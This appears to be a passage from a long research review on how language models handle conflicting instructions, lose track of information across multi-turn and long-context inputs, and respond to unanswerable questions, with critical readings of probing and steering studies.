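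Some of the added compliance was superficial. In one case the system message required the present tense, but a steered response began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The checking program looked for past-tense verbs and found none, so it counted this future-tense answer as compliant.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised SCR only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch between detection and steering in the same model. For deception and awareness of high stakes, one method found better directions for detection and another found better ones for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, so a tester can't assume either method will suit a new behaviour.

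In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120,000 prompts containing conflicting instructions. Probes trained to predict the outcome of each conflict improved quickly over the early layers and levelled off at about layer 10, with an AUROC above 0.89. Zeng then estimated how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the score of the answer's first token. In 25.61% of conflicts between system and user instructions, one raised the score and the other lowered it. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting the conflict, but it could also happen just because the instructions favour different first words.

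The system instruction had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.52% of these prompts. Zeng also tested prompts in which both instructions were in the user's message and one was described as having majority support. That instruction had at least as much influence as the other in 71.01% of them. This suggests that the model can favour one instruction over another but gives little weight to the system role.

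Zeng tried to use this difference to strengthen the system message, steering the model along the direction from the average state for system–user conflicts to the average state for conflicts with a majority. The test question was "What is the capital of China?", with an instruction to use fewer than 5 words in one message and more than 30 in the other. Steering shortened the answer whether the instruction to be brief was in the system message or the user message. At high strengths, a random direction also shortened it in one of the two arrangements. Zeng concludes that the steering strengthened instruction-following regardless of role, but a direction that simply shortens answers would give the same result.

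### Where the process breaks

A model's reasoning trace can also help locate a failure. Kariyappa and Suh divide the task into three stages, and a model can fail to follow the English-only rule at any of them. If the rule never appears in the trace, they call this an instruction identification failure. If the rule appears but the reasoning gives priority to the user's latest request, it is a conflict resolution failure. If the reasoning reaches the correct conclusion that the answer must be in English, but the answer is in French, it is a response realisation failure.

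The researchers tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts over rules such as letter case, word counts and required words. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between user and assistant after the system message and before the conflicting request. A program checked each response, and a judge model read the trace of every failure to find the first stage that went wrong.

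Violations generally became more common as the number of inserted exchanges grew, and the kind of failure also changed. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6 mostly failed at conflict resolution. With more, its traces increasingly omitted the system message's rule. Gemma had fewer failures, but they shifted the same way. This shift affects the remedy, because a reminder of the rule might help a model that has overlooked it but would do less for one that mentions the rule and then ranks it below the user's request.

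In conflicts over protected information, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at response realisation, and extra exchanges increased its failures only modestly. In one response realisation failure, the trace included a note that a protected word must not appear in the answer, but the answer contained it.

Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as a fallible record of the computation. If a trace leaves out the system message, they count it as an identification failure, even though the activations may still carry the instruction and affect the answer.

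### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

In a separate experiment, Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system message that included the English-only rule and ended the conversation with a request to rewrite the previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted exchange and never with eight. Yet when they asked it whether the latest request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it was almost always right, and it was nearly perfect at recognising that its own French response had broken the rule. The rule was still available to the model, so this failure differs from forgetting an instruction in a long conversation.

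The detection result is less impressive than it appears because the experiment used only one request, which always conflicted with the rule. A model that answered yes every time would have scored 100%. The question also showed the required answer format with "true" already filled in.

Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could often apply the instruction hierarchy when checking it was their whole task, even though they failed to apply it while doing something else. Better evidence for this comes from a test in which each model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if it found a violation. This reduced violations of ordinary rules by 81% to 99% across the three models. It had little effect on usefulness when the request and the system message were compatible, but it increased the median response time by 48%.

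Models may also detect a conflict without telling the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory constraints to 100 detailed requests, such as a ten-sentence minimum for an email that had to be exactly five sentences. The study first asked models whether each request contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 87.3%. F1 combines the proportion of conflicts that a model finds with the proportion of its reported conflicts that are real. Conflicts made up about half the test, so a model that always reported one would score about 67%.

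He and colleagues then simply gave the models the requests. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o responded without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, although its F1 score for detection was 84.9%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution and explaining it in 9%. Failing to mention a conflict is a failure whichever constraint the model follows, because the user may not realise that the response leaves out part of the request.

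Telling the models to look for conflicts and ask about them also made them ask when there were none. GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of requests with one conflict and 40% of requests with none. The other three models asked in 22% to 53% of requests without a conflict. Newer models may strike a better balance, but open models from 2025 and 2026 still rarely mention conflicts. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicts between two sources and searched the replies for key phrases. By that measure, no configuration mentioned the conflict in more than 2.92% of its replies.

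A model can also mention a conflict without resolving it correctly. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in 34.3% of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, far more often than any other model, but the system role had almost no effect on which instruction Gemma followed.

He and colleagues also found that the later of two conflicting constraints was more likely to win, whereas Laddha and colleagues found that the first line in a message usually won. Neither study supports a general rule about position, and the two used different models and prompts. The ConInstruct requests averaged 139 words before He and colleagues added any conflict, while Laddha and colleagues mostly used single lines.

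### An instruction against a pattern

An instruction can also conflict with what the assistant appears to have done earlier in the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told models to answer every question with a particular output, such as "USA". They then inserted up to 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, and asked one more question to see whether the model would follow the instruction or continue the pattern.

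With fixed answers like these, the 13 models followed the instruction between 1% and 99% of the time, averaged over conversations of different lengths. After three exchanges, only six models still followed it more than half the time. Scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability did not correlate significantly with the results. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction most often, at 99%, although it had a strongly negative SAD in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because here the instruction came from the user.

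Models resisted the pattern better when the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation or computer code, with the average rising from 27% to 43%. Camassa and Shiller tested two explanations on three of the models. In one test, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences on a set topic. The one-word labels gave little protection, averaging 43% against 39% for "USA". The sentences gave more, at 57% and 69% for two topics, so varied output seems to matter more than attention to the question. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, scoring higher on the labels (93%) than on the sentences (51% and 73%).

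Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when told to repeat true statements such as "The earth is round", but 6% of the time when told to repeat false ones such as "The earth is flat". In the second case, it continued the pattern of true statements instead.

Reasoning helped considerably, raising Hermes-4 70B's rate on fixed answers from 2% to 68%. One of this model's remaining failures was a clear case of response realisation. The trace concluded that every answer should be "USA", but the output was "EU". Another is harder to call a failure. The user had asked for translations into Russian, and the assistant had supplied 43 in French. After a long discussion of the contradiction, the trace concluded that the user had probably meant French. This is plausible, since the user had carried on without complaint.

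Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier answers were not their own and that the instruction still applied. Five of them then followed the instruction more often, and Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54%. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 100% to 52%, possibly by chance, because this test used fewer trials. The improvements suggest that some of the original failures occurred because the models treated the earlier answers as evidence of what the user wanted.

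### When no answer is clearly right

Calling a response an error requires a rule for which instruction takes priority. The hierarchy provides one for the English-only system message, but the developer may only have meant to set the language of ordinary answers and might not mind users getting translations. The hierarchy doesn't settle the conflict when a user asks for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten, because both constraints come from the same user. Following either one is defensible if the model tells the user what it has done.

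The developer's own rules can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and a judge model scored every response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The spread of these scores measured how much the models disagreed.

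Three judge models compared responses from five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. The judges found, by majority vote, that all five responses broke it in 0.7% of cases where the models largely agreed and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most. If five quite different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that follows them. In some cases, for example, the specification required models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving risky information, so both helping and refusing broke a principle.

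These figures include responses whose compliance the judges found ambiguous, as well as clear violations. The judges also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one judge accepted an educational explanation of how banks assess loans, while another decided it broke the rules because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. In such cases, the compliance score depends on how the judge interprets the specification as well as on the model's response.

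## Losing track of earlier information

A user mentions in a long conversation that she is vegetarian, and the model later suggests a chicken pie. This failure, often called forgetting, can happen in several ways. The software may have removed her message to make room for newer ones. If the message is still in the input, the network may fail to locate it, or may locate it but not use it in choosing a recipe. The model may also have suggested the pie before she mentioned her diet, and then kept adjusting that recipe instead of dropping it.

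Each cause calls for a different test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The message never reaches the model | Save the exact input and look for the message |
| The network doesn't locate the message | Move the message and leave the rest of the input unchanged |
| The network locates the message but doesn't use it | Ask the model to repeat the message, or look for it with a probe, and compare the result with the answer |
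| The model keeps an early guess | Give all the information in one message, or delete the model's earlier replies |

Asking the model to repeat the message is the easiest of these tests, but the question points the model to the message. So a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had located the message while generating the recipe.

### One instruction over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, introduced a test that exposes early guesses. They split a complete instruction into pieces called shards, and a simulated user reveals at most one shard per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered will have said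 three hours and must revise.

They tested 15 models on 600 instructions, ten times each, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. The average score fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% in sharded conversations. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 39%, which is an average of relative losses, not percentage points.

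Rewording explains little of this, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when the same shards came as a list in a single message. The scoring also favoured the conversations, which ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. A model could therefore make several attempts in a conversation but only one in reply to a single message.

Another comparison shows that the earlier conversation lowers the model's score even when the model has all the information in front of it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when the list of shards was the whole input, but 76.6% when the list came at the end of a sharded conversation. Adding the list still helped, since the model scored 59.1% in sharded conversations without it.

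Laban and colleagues report that models tend to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on that answer. Their translation test fits this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document no worse when it arrived two sentences at a time than when it arrived all at once, presumably because a new sentence rarely makes the translation of an earlier one wrong.

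### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model has become worse at a task or only less dependable. To separate these, Laban and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100 and calculate two figures for each instruction:

Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model summarises the same documents 11 times in each condition. With 11 scores in order, the 10th percentile is the second lowest and the 90th percentile is the second highest. These scores are invented:

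| Condition | Scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 78, 82, 84, 86, 88, 88, 90, 90, 92, 94, 96 | 88 | 94 | 12 |
| Sharded | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 66, 70, 74, 80, 88, 93 | 61 | 88 | 58 |

The model's best summaries are almost as good as before, but its worst are far worse. Laban and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 models. Compared with the full instruction, sharding lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%.

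This result is less informative for tasks whose answers are scored as simply right or wrong, which made up four of the six. A model that solves a problem in nine of 11 runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in only two. The average could therefore fall from 82% to 18% without changing either measure. Like a high pass@k score, high aptitude may reflect only an occasional lucky run.

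Lowering the temperature did little to make conversations more reliable. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model had the full instruction, but left it at about 30 in sharded conversations. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, including what the simulated user says next.

### Is the model misreading the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that the ability survives but disagree about the cause. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable attempt to help someone who has given too little information. But if the user replies with a fragment, such as another fact, without saying that the guess was wrong, the model may take this as approval and build on its mistake.

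Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows rules that a language model derived from examples, each pairing a failed conversation with a successful single message. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with the full instruction but only 48.5% in sharded conversations. The mediator raised the sharded score to 72.6%. The shards came in a logical order, so jumbled facts can't explain the drop.

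Another result is good evidence against simple forgetting as the explanation. A memory tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, whereas the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

But we would also expect the mediator to help if the model had understood the user and stuck to its own guess, because the rewritten request leaves out the model's earlier answers. One of the mediator's derived rules is to ignore them. Deleting the model's replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged would help show whether the model had misread the user or stuck to its guess.

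Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the information needed to work out what the user wants is missing from the conversation. That may be true in the early turns, but by the end of a sharded conversation the user has revealed everything, and the one-message list shows that this is nearly always enough. Their theory also concerns how differently people express themselves, which a test with one style of simulated user can't examine.

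As further support, they state that models of every size lose about 60% of their performance. They appear to have misread Laban and colleagues' results, in which the models kept about 61% on average and lost 39%.

### When the user changes the request

If misread intent is the cause, failures should be most common when it is hardest to tell what the user wants. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested three kinds of change in what a user wants during a conversation. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or stop searching and ask to book a table. Every conversation ends with the user wanting exactly what the original question asked for, so the model can be scored against the original answer.

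On 200 school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% with a single message. It scored 96.0% when two further messages added facts, 97.0% when two corrected earlier ones and 87.5% when two switched to a new task. With two changes of each kind, it scored 80.5%.

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two additions, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two switches. Its accuracy on the problems followed the same pattern, at 97.0%, 96.5% and 87.0%. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that working out the request is difficult, at least when the user changes tasks.

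Restating the request also helped. On database questions, GPT-5.5 scored 80% with a single message and 65% after two switches. When every message restated the user's full request so far, its score after two switches rose to 75%. The remaining gap of five questions in 100 could be chance.

In some tests, the model ran out of resources during the conversation and couldn't finish. On 50 software repair tasks, GPT-5.1's score fell from 72% to zero with all three kinds of change. It used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching the code. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 86% to 80% on the same tasks.

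Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when they ran sharded conversations on more recent models in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Average accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. The table gives the percentages for three of them, first for a single message and then for a sharded conversation.

| Model | Arithmetic | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
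|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

Both studies took their arithmetic problems from GSM8K, but GPT-5.5 lost three points in one and these models lost 18 to 42 in the other. One difference is that Tack and colleagues' user introduces new facts with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", while Chen and colleagues' user is told to be lazy and brief. The clearer phrasing may help the model recognize that its earlier answer needs to change, which would again support Liu and colleagues. However, Chen and colleagues also split the problems into more pieces and tested different models, so we can't tell whether the phrasing caused the difference.

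The database results call for some caution because seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% in conversation, even though they ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 5. Scores this close suggest that something in the test may be lowering them, such as an unstated expectation that the last reply will repeat the whole query.

Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested that Jairus might earn $0.90, then said this revision didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the correct answer is $6.

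Rejected proposals like this lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points in conversations and by 7.5 points when the problem, the proposal and the rejection all came in one message. The model can therefore confuse what the user has mentioned with what the user wants even without a long conversation.

Training can reduce these failures, contrary to Liu and colleagues' argument. Chen and colleagues trained four open models to respond to a conversation as they would to a single complete request. This raised the models' average accuracy by 10.8 points without giving them any history of a particular user's habits. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format used in the test, since the largest improvements were in tool calls, where ordinary training on correct answers also helped a lot.

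### When a search system supplies the text

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, compared cases where the search missed a passage, so the model never received it, with cases where the model failed to use the passages found. They split 750 questions into clues, such as a programme "created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and tested ten models with seven search methods.

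Rewording the questions as clues was enough to worsen some search results. BM25, a keyword search method, returned 45.6% of the needed passages in its top five results when given the original question, but only 18.6% when given all the clues in one message. Methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords were much less affected.

Sharded conversations lowered the answers' F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by an average of 5.1 points out of 100. The best-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. If every model relied on the same assumptions about a typical user, as Liu and colleagues suggest, we would expect more similar losses.

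Gemma's result may look better than it is, because the study scored each conversation by its best answer. A model that replaced a good answer with a bad one would not lose points. Gemma's unreliability also nearly doubled. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a smaller model from the same family fell from 98% to 40% on tool calls, so robustness in answering questions may not carry over to other tasks.

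Handa and Azad also compared cases in which the search found every passage needed for both the original question and the sharded conversation. Answers in the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower, which they interpret as a failure to use the evidence. But the model's input contained only the conversation so far and the passages from the current search. If the search found the passages in different turns, the model may never have had them all at once. Checking the input for the final answer would show whether the model failed to use a passage or no longer had it.

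### Moving a problem within a long prompt

In Kariyappa and Suh's experiments, models broke a rule more often as harmless exchanges accumulated after it. Adding exchanges changes both the length of the input and the position of the rule. A position test keeps the length fixed and moves only the relevant text.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other arithmetic problems and their solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Each figure comes from 50 problems, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

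The model could still use information in the middle of a prompt. When the filler was encyclopedia and news text of the same length, it scored two points higher with the problem in the middle than at the end. With arithmetic filler, models that got the problem wrong often seem to have answered a filler problem instead. Among the first five models tested, 76% of errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% of errors on problems at the end.

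Newer models did better with solved problems as filler. At 64,000 tokens, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 all scored within four points of their accuracy at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro still fell from 100% to 68%.

When the filler was unsolved problems, however, all four newer models did worse with the target problem in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. The result of such a test depends on how clearly the prompt marks the problem to solve, because when a prompt contains hundreds of unanswered questions, answering the last one is somewhat reasonable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from other questions may explain what they call sensitivity to position.

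Another test left the problem in the middle and added a second copy at the end, to check that the models could still solve it amid so much filler. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped less, raising MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 22% to 70%, compared with 98% when one copy was at the end.

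Zhang and colleagues call this duplicate-at-end check a consistency test, not proof of a mechanism. The extra copy repeats the problem and makes it more recent and more prominent, so the check can't show which of these helped. The model could also solve the copy at the end without using the one in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, the copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models tested. The other two remained 10 and 12 points below their accuracy with the problem placed at the end.

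### Formatting instructions and a second task

A model can also fail to follow an instruction when the user adds another task to the same message. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) took 90 requests with a formatting rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters, and added a second task after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". A program checked whether the response obeyed the rule.

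Without a second task, the three models followed the rules 86% to 89% of the time. The second task usually lowered this by a few percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell the most, from 89.3% to 68.5% when it also had to solve five arithmetic problems. Adding more problems didn't always lower the rate more, as OpenAI's o4-mini followed the rules 71.1% of the time with three problems and 82.4% with five.

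Mittal compares these failures to lapses in prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response, dropping by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the second task was one arithmetic problem. Compliance with rules against using commas or certain words barely changed, perhaps because these rules apply at every token rather than only at a later point in the response.

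Ambiguous instructions are a simpler explanation for many of the failures. Suppose a user asks for an essay that ends with a particular phrase, and then for the answer to a sum. A model might end the essay with the phrase and put the sum after it. The program checks the whole response, so it would count this as a failure even though the model followed a sensible reading of the request. The ambiguity affects rules about endings more than rules that apply throughout, which is the pattern Mittal found. A fairer test would state that the rule covers both answers.

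Mittal also tried putting the rule under a heading marked "important" and adding a reminder at the end. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than without a second task. But these prompts left out the first task, such as the essay, so the model had less to do and the rule could apply to only one answer. This may have contributed as much to the improvement as the reminder did.

Formatting rules also appeared to make the models worse at arithmetic. The most striking drop, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, is between scores on different tasks. The 27% is for sets of three arithmetic problems with a formatting rule, while the 93% is an average over single questions, some of them about general knowledge. A proper control would use the same sets of problems without the rule.

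### Locating a passage without using it

Behavioural tests can show that a model fails to use earlier text, but not whether the network has located that text. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, examined this with probes on three small open models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In one task, the model was given 100 pairs of random codes and had to return the second code of a pair when given the first. In the other, it was given 30 documents and had to answer a question using one of them.

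Lu and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the position of the right pair or document from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the codes, the best probe was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong code or reported that the pair was missing. For the documents, the best probe was also right more often than the model. They call this "know but don't tell".

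A simple text search of the prompt could find the matching code's position. The probe, however, had only the activations at the last token, so the network had carried information about the position there from much earlier in the text. This makes it unlikely that the model failed because it had never located the pair.

The position of information in the middle of the prompt took more layers to become readable than that of information at the beginning or end. With 35 to 50 documents, the model was also less accurate for positions where the probe peaked in a later layer. The network may locate some passages too late to make full use of them, but the later peak and the lower accuracy could also both result from those passages being harder to find.

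"Know" may be too strong for what the probe detects. The probe only predicts a code's position, such as the 43rd pair, which is easier than reproducing a long random code. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a passage and quoting from it are different abilities. Testing whether the network uses the position would require activation patching, with the saved state taken from a prompt where the target is in another position.

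## Missing premises, conflicting facts and pushback

A model can use everything in its input and still go wrong, because the input may leave out a fact it needs or contradict what it learned in training. Three kinds of stress prompt test how a model copes with this:

- An unanswerable question: "A baker fills 6 trays with rolls. How many rolls does she bake?"
- A passage that conflicts with training: the prompt gives New York as the capital of France, then asks for the capital.
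- Pushback on a correct answer: the model answers "Paris", and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

A consistent model would point out the missing number, question the claim about New York, and keep answering "Paris" unless it had a reason to change.

### Recognising an unanswerable question

Models often answer such questions anyway, as did most of the models Golsefid tested when a premise was impossible. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can represent internally that a mathematics problem is unsolvable but still fail to decline it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal signal extends to other unanswerable questions.

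They used six open models and six datasets of about 600 questions each, half of them answerable. In two datasets, the unanswerable questions are math problems that lack a necessary fact. In another two, each question comes with a passage that may not contain the answer. The last two include questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, then applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

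The probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. They also worked well when tested on another dataset whose questions lacked the same kind of information, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two reading sets. Scores between mathematics and one of the reading sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model.

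Kamiński and colleagues compared the probes with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order. The answerable and unanswerable versions are nearly identical in one mathematics set and one reading set, where this classifier scored only 0.24 and 0.48 respectively. The probes must therefore have used more than vocabulary on those sets.

The evidence is weaker for questions that nobody can answer. Probes trained on one set of these questions scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on a mathematics set. The network may represent the two kinds of question separately, or the probes may have learned to recognise a difference in style. The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.94 on both sets of unknowable questions, because the answerable questions in those sets came from trivia collections and had a different style. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that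 the words could predict, transfer to mathematics rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. They leave open whether the representations are separate.

The probes failed when the user gave the facts over several messages. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one detail at a time, as in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations, and labelled each turn by whether the user had supplied enough information. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had previously worked best. Across the four models, the probes classified the information as complete too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

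Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on how far the conversation had progressed. When the researchers compared conversations at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a bag-of-words classifier applied to the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations contain the information, but there is no evidence that they contain more than the visible text does.

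### Why acting on the signal helped so little

Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe as a gate. If the probe estimated at least a 50% probability that information was missing, the model asked for clarification before answering. In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The user first mentioned only the 6 trays. The probe estimated a probability of 0.995, so Qwen3.5-9B asked how many muffins each tray held. At the next turn the probability was 0.79, and the model asked the price. The probability then fell to 0.35, although the user had not yet mentioned the donation, and the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108.

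The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result. For the recap, the model received a restatement of all the user's messages before its final answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Asking at random turns | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Asking when the probe fires | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
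| Asking when something is truly missing | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

The probe's timing was much better than chance, but the probe clearly improved on ordinary replies in only two models and made Qwen worse. Better detection would not have helped much, because even a gate with perfect information scored at most eight points higher. Missing an incomplete turn usually did little harm, since the model revised its answer once the remaining details arrived, as in the muffin example. The questions were often unhelpful too. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe's gate, the model asked at least one question that the simulated user had no information to answer.

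With single questions, the gate made the model decline instead of asking. Models then answered correctly or declined, as appropriate, 15 to 21 percentage points more often, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked better in all four models. The gate's threshold was the problem, because a probe can rank questions correctly within each dataset but give higher scores overall in one dataset than in another. In the two models where the researchers checked this, the gate made the model decline 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions in one reading set.

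Changing the activations directly may work better than a gate. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) adds each candidate direction to the activations and keeps the one that most increases the model's tendency to answer "unanswerable". *Dr. No* (2026) reports that steering helped a two-billion-parameter Qwen model recognise unanswerable problems and largely preserved its accuracy on answerable ones, but worked less well on MuSiQue, a reading task that requires combining several facts.

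In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo and He (2026) raised a small model's rate of correct behaviour from 38% to about 75% on a reasoning task in which some contexts lacked the answer. Part of that gain came from a separate change to the activations that improved the model's answers when the context was sufficient. These results are promising, but they come from small models and depend on the task.

Instructions can also forbid a model to decline. In an informal experiment posted online, eight models were asked about invented places. They avoided making up an answer 90.7% of the time when the system message told them to try to answer even if uncertain, but only 64.7% of the time when it demanded direct answers and forbade "I don't know". Most of the models were asked about 90 questions per condition, so a drop this large is unlikely to be chance for those models and wordings. But the experiment used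 only one wording per condition, and the ban may not be the whole cause because the stricter message also demanded directness. A model that invents an answer under the stricter message is also obeying the developer, so the result partly measures instruction-following.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

In the second prompt, the model has a fact from training (Paris) and a competing claim in its context (New York). Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used patching to see which answer was more prominent as the model reasoned. They took a state from one layer and token position and inserted it into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the state for "x". If the model then generated text that mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as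 present in the original state. The dominance of an answer b is the proportion of states in which it is present:

D(b) = (1/(nL)) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(hᵢ,ℓ, b)

Here n is the number of token positions, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the state at position i and layer ℓ produces text that mentions b, and 0 otherwise. D(Paris) − D(New York) is positive when more states produce text that mentions Paris, the remembered answer, than New York.

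They tested many such facts, using only questions that the models answered correctly when the prompt contained no false claim. In Gemma-3-27B, the median difference was 0.45 with no claim and 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer neutrally, as in "New York is a city". It fell to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the wrong answer, so merely mentioning that answer explains little of the change. The difference was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia, further towards the wrong answer than the −0.22 for an anonymous Reddit post. Llama-3.3-70B still favored the correct answer after a plain assertion, with a difference of 0.21.

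To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers injected a state containing the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the model's preference in the intended direction on 67% to 85% of factual questions, compared with 50% by chance. It changed the final answer less often, in 28% of Llama's responses, compared with 4.6% for random noise of the same size and 6.5% for an unrelated state. The final answer still changed in 19% of responses when they also forced Llama to reproduce its original reasoning word for word, so the hidden states influenced the decision without changing the written reasoning.

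In cases where the model had originally given the remembered answer, they then injected both answers at once to increase the conflict between them. This changed 10.3% of answers when the prompt told the model to trust the user's claim, but only 1.4% when it told the model to trust its own knowledge. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model monitors internal conflict and relies more on the instruction when the conflict is strong.

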